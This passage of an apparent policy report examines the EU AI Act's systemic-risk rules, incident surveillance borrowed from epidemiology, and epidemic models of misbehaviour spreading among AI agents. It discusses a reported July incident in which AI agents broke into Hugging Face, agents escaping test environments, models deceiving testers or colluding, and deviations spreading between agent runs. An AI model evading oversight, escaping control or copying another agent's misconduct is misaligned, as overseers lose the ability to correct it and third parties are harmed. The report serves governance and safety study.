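So broad a definition would be hard for a regulator to apply to every new model, so Article 51 adds a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just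 below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and exceed it. Carey cites an estimate that about 25 models had exceeded the threshold by 2025.

A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, tools and number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have wide reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

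### Three EU laws, three meanings

The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) uses "systemic risk" in its financial sense. The Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs online platforms, lists systemic risks without defining the term. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares both laws with the AI Act.

| | Finance (ESRB regulation) | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
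|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Shocks from inside or outside the financial system | Design, operation or use of a very large platform | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models |
| What it threatens | The financial system and, through it, the wider economy | Four groups: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, civic debate and public security; public health, minors and gender-based violence | The EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
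| How harm spreads | Between firms and markets | Among users | From a model to products built on it |
| What triggers extra duties | For banks, a high score for systemic importance | 45 million monthly users in the EU | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation |

Only the financial definition requires that a whole system could be disrupted. This gives the AI Act one advantage, because a model that could help a group make a biological weapon can qualify by itself, while the banking approach could overlook such a model if it had few links to anything else. But an official who knows the term from banking might wrongly assume that somebody has examined how models depend on one another.

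The market condition is also a problem because discrimination or damage to democratic debate may have little measurable effect on trade. The condition probably reflects the AI Act's legal basis, which is the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. But the Digital Services Act has the same basis and no such condition, so lawmakers could apparently have left it out. Hacker and colleagues propose interpreting "market" to include the rights that EU law protects within it, and eventually deleting the condition.

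EU AI law largely leaves out the danger that "systemic risk" originally described. In *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024) examined the draft Act as it stood in early 2023. Its "high-risk" category concerned harm to individuals, and in finance it covered only AI that scores people's creditworthiness, because such systems can discriminate. It did not cover the risk that many lenders would use similar scoring models and make the same mistakes. Keller and colleagues found no justification for this omission. Existing rules covered some uses, such as algorithmic trading, but the ESRB itself had said that systemic cyber risk needed more work.

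The systemic-risk category in the final Act doesn't fill this gap. Recital 110 mentions economic security, but Article 3(65) does not name financial stability. Suppose that the hundred firms in the monoculture calculation are banks, and that their shared model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is too little compute to trigger the Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities, and a hundred business users are far below the 10,000 at which Annex XIII presumes wide reach. The Commission could still try to designate the model, but it would need to show that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models. The Act's systemic-risk rules might therefore not apply to a case that a bank supervisor would recognise as systemic.

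### How loss of control became a legal duty

Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This phrase combines two research terms, loss of control and misalignment, but imposes no duties. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyber-attack. Article 55 does not mention loss of control, so a developer could have argued that it should focus on other risks.

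The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, largely removes that argument. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in another way. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
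- cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation

The procedure is the same for all four. The developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the result with limits it set beforehand, adds safeguards, and may proceed only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Before release, it sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must keep monitoring the model afterwards.

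The tests have to differ, however. For weapons, testers would check whether the model helps a novice complete steps that used to require an expert. For cyber-attacks, they could use a benchmark such as ExploitGym, and for manipulation they could measure whether the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour. Loss of control is harder to test because it depends both on whether a model could evade oversight and on whether it tends to try.

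The researchers' definition depends on whether people can readily correct or stop the system. The wording had changed by the time of the Code, which defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It is unclear whether the July incident meets the researchers' definition, because OpenAI could stop the test once it understood what was happening. The incident fits the Code's wording better, since OpenAI had not been reliably directing its agents. But the Code refers to "a model", whereas much of what happened in July depended on contact between hundreds of agents.

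The evidence required has changed even more. A researcher can support a claim about loss of control with an experiment or transcripts showing that something can happen. A signatory to the Code must explain before release why it considers the risk acceptable, and the Commission can act before any damage occurs. As in drug approval, the company has to produce the evidence, but here it also sets the limits, mainly in terms of what the model can do. A model with a modest capability and a strong tendency to misuse it might stay below those limits. Signatories must also reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers, but it would be difficult to prove that they had succeeded.

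The Code gives less weight to fundamental rights, listing them among the types of risk that developers should consider but not among the four that they must always assess. Carey, who noticed this in earlier drafts, suggests that developers may limit systemic risk to what they can quantify and model. That can't be the whole explanation, since loss of control, one of the four, is at least as hard to measure as discrimination. Hacker and colleagues describe the final list as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention for harms already occurring.

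### Links between models

Hacker and colleagues compare definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and other fields, and derive four criteria from them. The criteria are how much of a system the harm would affect, whether it would damage society beyond the sum of individual losses, whether people could reverse it, and whether complex connections could make it spread unpredictably.

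They also distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise. One widely used model can fail everywhere at once, as in the monoculture calculation. Several models can fail together because they share training data or interact. A model can become more dangerous inside a large platform, as when Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent on the social network X. Finally, an institution can come to depend on a model, as when a police force uses biased predictions to decide where to send officers.

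Their central criticism is that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas research on financial crises concentrates on interactions between parts of a system. The July agents support this criticism, since testing one agent alone would not have shown what hundreds would do once they could leave each other messages. Recital 110 mentions interaction and chain reactions, and under the Code, developers should consider whether a model might collude with others. But these provisions matter only after a model has been classified, and models are classified one at a time. Several models below the threshold could interact dangerously without any of their developers having a duty to check for it.

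The AI Act and the Digital Services Act can also leave a gap between them. If a model is part of a very large platform, Recital 118 presumes that the platform's risk assessment satisfies the AI Act unless a significant new risk appears. Hacker and colleagues think this presumption can work only if the assessment covers the combined effects of model and platform.

### What counts as "specific"

The meaning of "specific" in Article 3(65) determines how much else the Act misses. If it means that a kind of risk exists only in the most advanced models, hardly anything qualifies, because older models can also help with cyber-attacks. If it's enough that the most advanced models have the relevant ability, almost anything qualifies, including a chatbot's everyday mistakes. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that the law is best read as requiring the risk to be significantly greater in the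 most advanced models. Suppose one harm costs Europeans €900 million a year whichever model they use, while another costs €10 million with older models and €100 million with the newest. Under this reading, only the second would count, although the first is nine times as large.

This reading makes it hard to include hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact). A 2024 study that Hacker and colleagues cite found a hallucination rate of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for the more advanced GPT-4. An advanced model's errors may be more convincing, but that is hard to establish in general. Environmental damage fits better, because the most advanced models use far more energy. The evidence on whether more advanced models discriminate more is mixed, but Hacker and colleagues would include discrimination because people use those models so widely.

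All three harms can count as systemic under their own four criteria. This breadth is a weakness because they set no minimum for any criterion, so a regulator could struggle to say which large harms were not systemic. Their answer is for the law to define systemic risk broadly and then state openly and separately which developers must act on it.

### ESM3 and the meaning of "general-purpose"

ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins. A user gives it partial information about a protein's sequence, shape or function, and it predicts the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that access to ESM3 could make it easier to carry out four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the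 real danger.

A model can carry systemic risk under the AI Act only if it is general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines suggest testing this by asking whether the model took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language. ESM3 generates proteins, so it may not qualify. Lawmakers seem to have had such models in mind, because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider. But the Commission can't use the Annex until it has accepted that the model is general-purpose.

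The smallest version, which anyone can download, may also fall below the guidelines' threshold for training compute. Qureshi and colleagues say that training it took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, more than ten times the threshold. But it has 1.4 billion parameters, and by the rule of thumb one pass through 771 billion tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. Their figure more plausibly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's filtered service. If so, the downloadable version probably fails both parts of the test.

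Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies. They think the easiest short-term solution is for the Commission to treat a wide range of tasks within biology as general enough and then designate ESM3, ideally with revised guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Lawmakers could also amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to be designated, or add biological models to the EU's export controls. An amendment would be slow, but nobody would then have to argue that a protein model is general-purpose.

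### The case for a crude threshold

The threshold's defenders can reply that a legal duty needs a trigger that both a company and a regulator can check. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody can count a model's users until after release. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but their results are open to dispute, and evaluation awareness can distort them. The Digital Services Act and the Basel rules for large banks also use numbers that only approximate the danger.

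Hacker and colleagues accept most of this argument. They agree that a threshold can spare small firms, give companies certainty and direct regulators to the most likely sources of harm. They object to writing the threshold into the definition, because this implies that less advanced models cannot pose systemic risks. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidance that some models below the threshold may pose such risks. Separating the definition from the threshold would therefore have few drawbacks and make the law more accurate.

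The label also gave regulators a basis for acting on harms that nobody could yet prove. The Act covers damage that is only reasonably foreseeable, whereas a victim who sues has to show damage. Carey objects that "systemic risk" mostly stands for uncertainty about what these models might do, which lets developers decide what it means. He wrote while experts were still drafting the Code, which has since named four risks and a procedure for assessing them. Part of his objection still holds, because developers continue to set their own limits.

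Finally, Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, which it can do without a full legislative procedure. Whether the threshold should rise or fall is less clear. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2027, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as hardware improves, more models with ordinary abilities will exceed the current threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission cannot use this power to change the definition in Article 3(65), so the problems with "specific" and "market" would remain.

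### Enforcement in late 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. That is much less than the $50 billion of expected harm from the hypothetical release, so the power to withdraw a model probably matters more.

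The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but it did not change the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These texts set out what the Commission may do, but they do not show whether it has opened a case against any developer.

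The break-in at Hugging Face happened about three weeks before the new enforcement powers took effect. Even now, much of it might fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. That exclusion could cover the research model that ran most of the July agents. The Commission would have a firmer basis for asking about GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents and was already in public use.

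## Counting AI harms the way health agencies count disease

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so the AI Office should build up a list of them. A health agency wouldn't treat such a list as a measure of the amount of harm, because the number of reported cases of a disease depends partly on how many people were exposed and how many of the sick saw a doctor who reported the case. Epidemiologists have standard ways of adjusting for both.

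### From reports to rates

A health agency may change its case definition during an outbreak. At first it might count everyone with a fever and a rash, and later only people with a positive laboratory test. The total can then fall even if nobody has recovered. AI harms have no agreed case definition. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites OECD work that found that laws and databases differ on whether a near miss counts and whether someone must have been harmed.

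Reports also arrive late, which makes the latest month look better than it was. If an agency usually receives half of a month's reports by the end of that month, 30 reports by then suggest a total of about 60 cases. Epidemiologists call this correction nowcasting.

Many cases never reach the agency at all, though it can estimate the share it misses by testing a random sample of the population. It then divides the corrected count by an exposure denominator, which for AI would be the amount of use. The number of reports is therefore a product of three things:

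reported incidents = use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose reported AI incidents rise from 100 to 200 in a year. Over the same year, AI use triples, and the share of incidents reported rises from 20 to 40 per cent because journalists have become interested.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share reported | 20% | 40% |
| True incidents | 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 | 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 |
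| Uses | 1 million | 3 million |
| True incidents per million uses | 500 | 167 |

Reports have doubled, but the true number of incidents hasn't changed and the rate per use has fallen by two thirds. This result depends heavily on the share of incidents that are reported, which is usually the hardest number to find. If the share had stayed at 20 per cent, there would have been 1,000 incidents in the second year, and the rate would have fallen by only a third. If it had dropped to 10 per cent, there would have been 2,000, and the rate would have risen by a third.

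When agencies can't determine these numbers precisely, they often base decisions on the phase of an epidemic instead. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had poor counts but still had to decide when to close schools. They classed the epidemic as emerging, accelerating, peaking, declining or endemic (settled at a steady level) and matched their measures to the phase. Officials can recognise acceleration without knowing the true number of cases, as long as the share of cases reported isn't changing quickly.

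### Six phases for AI incidents

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI by proposing to assign each type of incident to one of six phases.

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody looked |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents at a very low rate, without sustained growth |
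| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and effective controls do not yet exist |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

A type of harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance when a safeguard stops working. During the first two phases, regulators would only monitor the harm. They would send investigators when it was expanding rapidly or had become endemic without controls.

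The data come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports. In October 2025 it held 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents. Journalists already treat statements from the database as research findings. Early in 2026 a post on the database's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

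Abraham and colleagues first tried to use a statistical model to determine the phase. Their method corrects the counts for late reporting, divides them by a measure of exposure and adjusts for swings in media attention. Algorithms then search for lasting shifts in the series, and each month is assigned a phase using simple rules based on level and trend.

### Self-driving cars in California

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. The researchers could therefore check phases derived from the news against a nearly complete official record, which exists for hardly any other AI harm.

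The database held 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. In the months compared, it never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

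The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is full, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.06.

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while the state had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. The phases matched in 13 of the remaining 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. The case definitions also differed, because the database included crashes of human-supervised Teslas, which Abraham and colleagues don't regard as autonomous. Even so, a regulator couldn't rely on a method that was right in a third of the months for which it had data.

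The mileage figures show why a denominator matters, though not very clearly. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents reported in the news stayed flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues infer that the incidents are explained by more driving rather than worse driving. But the decline may not be real, because a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27 per cent of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

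They conclude that neither their model nor others like it can determine risk without expert judgement, and they show how an expert might use the same news reports. They set aside the Tesla crashes, saw that nearly all the other incidents were in California, and read the reports for signs of which companies were deploying cars there. They found three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's exit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

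The evidence that the model fails is stronger than the evidence that experts succeed. Abraham and colleagues did the reasoning themselves instead of giving the reports to an independent panel. They also assumed that companies don't let their cars become more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents reflect changes in miles driven. That may be a fair assumption about carmakers, but growing danger is one of the main things a phase is supposed to show. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the turning points mark changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

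### Deepfakes and the choice of label

No official record exists for deepfakes, and nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from between March 2017 and September 2025. To estimate exposure, they counted how many users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had starred (roughly, bookmarked) eight popular deepfake tools, giving older stars less weight.

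After these adjustments, the risk rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months, although the raw count did not surge until 2023. Changing the weighting of old stars and several other settings did not remove the shift. These checks can't show that stars are a good measure of use, and one person with one tool can make thousands of deepfakes.

Under the study's six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 is "endemic, mitigated". The researchers chose "unmitigated" instead because nobody had shown that any intervention produces a lasting reduction in deepfake risk. They may well be right, but the two labels call for different responses, so a minister should know that the label reflects the researchers' judgment rather than the model's result.

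Experts must also judge whether anyone can act on a phase. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests immediately, and regulators had only a few other companies to deal with. By contrast, programmers had copied the deepfake tools thousands of times before any regulator took an interest. Abraham and colleagues report that risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, but did not fall after broad measures such as the AI Act. The TikTok result is weak evidence because hardly any incidents were recorded at the time.

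### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler method in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a companion study that shares several authors with the first. The method compares only two periods. The analyst first writes a question in a fixed form, which serves as a case definition: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in a given time?

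The analyst next estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available. That may be a direct measurement, a combination of partial sources or a range from experts. If the top of the plausible range is more than a hundred times the bottom, the analyst should decline to answer. Otherwise, the trends in use and in harm per use determine which of four labels applies. A harm is escalating if harm per use rises while use grows or holds steady, and mitigating if use grows but harm per use doesn't. If use falls, the harm is concentrating when each use becomes more harmful and receding when each use becomes less harmful.

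The main case concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that figure to all chatbots gives roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's published tests suggest that its models responded badly about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year. These rates imply 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

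Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.56 of its previous level. (The paper inverts this division.) The label is "mitigating", although 1.6 million more conversations went badly than the year before. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the label does not measure the scale of the harm, and a press release that used only the label would be misleading. Once they allow for uncertainty, they give "mitigating" a probability of 59 per cent, "unclassifiable" 32 per cent and "escalating" 10 per cent.

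Even that may be too confident. The estimate of harm is exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests, so the fall in harm per conversation is just the fall in that share, from 60 per cent to an average of about 33 per cent. The result depends on one company's tests of its own models, using conversations it describes as challenging, and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved equally. News reports would have been a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database yielded two harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, and almost all of the increase came from two entries that each summarised a large number of cases.

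The method couldn't classify deepfake scams or cyber-attacks because attackers don't declare their attempts and most failures go unreported. This doesn't strictly contradict the other study, which covered deepfakes of all kinds. But leaving these harms unclassified looks like the sounder choice, because GitHub stars indicate little about use.

### Wider proposals

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and American law required warnings on cigarette packets from the mid-1960s. Scientists began to identify the molecular mechanism only in 1976. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *AI Epidemiology*, argues that people can likewise find patterns in AI failures without understanding what happens inside a model. Software called Logia would record each recommendation an AI system makes to a professional such as a doctor or a loan officer, score it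 for accuracy and conformity with guidelines, and note whether the professional followed it. If doctors had overruled most similar recommendations, Logia would warn the next doctor.

The only test on patients' cases covered three eye conditions, and one ophthalmologist agreed with 17 of the 18 entries that a simulated version of Logia produced. This is weak evidence that software can summarise and score a recommendation, and no evidence that the scores predict failure, which Tempest-Walters says would take more than 500 cases to study. The paper also reports an "intraclass correlation" of 0.89, but that number is just the proportion of scores that agreed, eight out of nine. The contact address on the paper belongs to the firm behind Logia.

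Logia counts a recommendation as a failure when an expert overrules it, so a prejudiced loan officer would teach it that fair recommendations are unreliable. Tempest-Walters would correct this by tracking what happens to the loan or the patient. That should help where outcomes appear quickly, but it can't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as something whole populations are exposed to, like the air in a city. It distinguishes personal exposure, which comes from choosing to use a chatbot, from ambient exposure, which comes from other people's use of AI, as when an insurer's algorithm assesses a claim. People who have never used a chatbot can still have a lot of ambient exposure, so a study comparing users with non-users may miss part of AI's effect.

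Parikh and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of 1,163 American adults, of whom 57 per cent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose and 17 per cent used AI for health. Among people without a high-school diploma, 73 per cent rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 per cent of graduates. The survey measures exposure, but they found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes, so their framework is still a research plan. They also point out that AI, unlike air pollution, has benefits. Moderate use might be good for people and heavy use bad, in which case minimising exposure would be a mistake.

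Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, recommends regulating AI through harm reduction, an approach from public health. It means accepting an imperfect measure that helps now instead of waiting for an ideal one. Needle exchanges are a familiar example. For AI, this would mean starting with voluntary standards, which can change as fast as the technology, and giving them legal backing later. The EU's Code of Practice works roughly like this.

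Schmit also recommends One Health, an approach that treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected. Antibiotic resistance, for example, develops on farms as well as in hospitals, so separate AI rules for medicine and agriculture could make it harder to combine the data needed to fight it. The paper is a viewpoint and tests neither idea. It cites the success of voluntary standards in other industries, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether AI companies will follow standards that cost them money.

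### What companies must report

Surveillance of AI harms could draw on several new reporting duties. For models with systemic risk, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

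Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission says the duty is meant to detect risks early. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendments postponed many of the rules for such systems, so it may supply little data for some time. Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody has a mandate to combine the national reports with the AI Office's or to publish them.

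California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the definition of such an incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July break-in injured nobody, so it could probably have qualified only under that category, and METR saw no reasoning about deceiving humans.

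A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. It need not include how much the model was used, so the state will receive incident counts without the usage figures needed to calculate rates. Large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes these submissions as confidential.

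Outside researchers will see very little of this. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even the copies for legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and a similar law takes effect in New York that year. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

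### Learning before the first catastrophe

Surveillance is a way to learn from repeated harm. Doll and Hill could compare hundreds of lung cancer patients with other people, but nobody can wait for a series of AI catastrophes before studying the risk.

Even for ordinary harms, AI products may change too fast for report counts to show whether a new version is safer. Suppose a harm produces two reports a month, more than three times the average for self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database, and a new version halves the risk. After three months, an analyst would expect three reports instead of six. But there would be three or fewer 15 per cent of the time even if the new version were no safer. If the developer then replaces the model again, the count has to start again. Pooling several versions gives more cases but assumes that the versions are alike.

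Companies also hold the usage data. Parikh and colleagues compare research based on this data to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes, because it leaves out everyone who doesn't use the product. They want laws that require data-sharing while protecting privacy, and registries like those that collect reports of medicines' side effects. Until such laws exist, an estimate like the one for self-harm is possible only when a company decides to publish the figures.

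Counting near misses partly solves the problem of waiting for harm to occur. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites international aviation rules, which require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and the Basel rules, which use near misses in managing banks' operational risk. For AI, agencies could count blocked break-ins and escapes from test environments that did no damage. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June was such an event, and it came before the harm to Hugging Face. Developers also know how many tests they run, so they can report the rate of near misses per test.

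If agents escape in 40 of every million test runs, and one escape in a thousand would cause serious damage, the expected number of serious accidents is 0.04 per million runs. A developer can count the escapes but can only guess what fraction would cause serious damage until accidents have happened. Halving the escapes would halve the danger only if the prevented escapes were, on average, as dangerous as the rest, and the easiest ones to prevent may well be harmless. A model that behaved well until it could do serious damage would produce no near misses.

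Counting near misses also gives developers another reason to keep thin records, because a company that looks harder will find more of them and plaintiffs can use what it finds. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability, or giving them regulatory credit, when they voluntarily disclose near misses. This protection would have to be limited to the report itself, or a company could avoid paying for real damage by reporting it.

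World Health Organization rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox or of a new type of influenza. An equivalent list for AI might include the theft of a frontier model or an agent's unauthorised access to the public internet, whether or not anyone was harmed. California's current definition of a reportable incident would exclude most such events. Like a financial stress test, such a list would cover only dangers that someone has already thought of.

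## Modelling the spread of unsafe behaviour between AI agents

A single case of smallpox worries health agencies because it can cause others. An incident rate doesn't capture this danger because it counts each incident as a separate event. When AI agents can read one another's messages, misconduct by one may make misconduct by others more likely. Epidemiologists have a simple model of harms that spread this way, and an official can work out its two most useful results by hand.

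### The epidemic model and its threshold

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the susceptible-infected-recovered model in 1927. It divides a population of *N* people into *S* who are susceptible, *I* who are infected and *Z* who have recovered and cannot catch the disease again. (Textbooks usually call the last group *R*, which is easy to confuse with the reproduction number.) The groups change at these rates:

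d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − γ*I*

d*Z*/d*t* = γ*I*

Each day, β*SI*/*N* people become infected and γ*I* recover. One infected person would infect β people per day if everyone else were susceptible, and an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that one case causes, is therefore β/γ in this model. For example, if β is 0.6 and infections last five days on average, R is 3.

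*Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) distinguishes the basic reproduction number, which assumes that everyone is susceptible, from the effective one, which describes the population as it is at a given time. If the basic number is 3, the effective number falls to 1 once only a third of the population is susceptible. New infections then decline, but they don't stop at once, because people who are already infected keep infecting others. Without intervention, this outbreak would eventually reach about 94 per cent of the population.

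If R is below 1, an outbreak dies out. One case causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on, which gives a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

An outbreak that starts with one case averages 5 cases in total at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95. A small reduction in R prevents more cases when R is close to 1. Reducing R from 0.95 to 0.90 halves the average outbreak from 20 cases to 10, while reducing it from 0.50 to 0.45 prevents less than a fifth of a case.

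If R is above 1, an outbreak can grow until it runs short of susceptible people, though it may die out early by chance. If a share *p* of the population resists, each case causes R(1 − *p*) others. This number is below 1, and spread stops, when *p* is more than 1 − 1/R. More than two thirds of the population must therefore resist if R is 3, and more than a third if R is 1.5.

This rule assumes random mixing, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Averages can also mislead when some people infect far more others than most do. Suppose one infected person in ten infects 20 others and the rest infect nobody. R is 2, yet nine out of ten first cases lead to no others, so an agency that had seen several introductions die out might wrongly conclude that R was below 1. *Turbulent Epidemics* (2026) finds that when people differ in both infectiousness and susceptibility, even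 defining a basic reproduction number is no longer straightforward.

Groups of agents that look safe separately can also be unsafe together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with a group of closely connected agents and a group of more isolated ones. Each case among the connected agents causes 0.75 new cases in its own group and 0.40 in the other. Each case among the isolated agents causes 0.45 new cases in its own group and 0.55 among the connected agents. Taken separately, each group has an R below 1, but R for the two together is 1.09. In the same example, stricter isolation and faster removal of affected agents reduce the combined R to 0.38.

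### Collective loss of control as an epidemic

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent applied this kind of model to AI agents in September 2026 to explain how a group of agents could get out of control when each rarely misbehaves by itself. In their explanation, an agent in rare cases deviates first, other agents adopt the same behaviour, and agents recover when they correct themselves or somebody stops them. The behaviour spreads without changing the models' parameters, so the infected unit is one run of an agent, and other runs of the same model may be unaffected.

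A first deviation can be likely over many decisions even if it is rare in any one of them. If each of *M* independent decisions has a chance *p* of producing a deviation, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one deviation in a million decisions is 63 per cent.

How far the behaviour spreads after a first deviation depends on R. In the simplest version of the model, R is the number of agents that a deviating agent reaches before it recovers, multiplied by the share of them that adopt its behaviour and can pass it on. If it reaches four others and 40 per cent adopt the behaviour, R is 1.6. Stopping the agent in half the time would reduce its contacts to two and R to 0.8, so each first deviation would lead to an average of five cases, including the first. Training that only made first deviations rarer would leave R at 1.6, so there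 would be fewer outbreaks, but each could grow as large as before.

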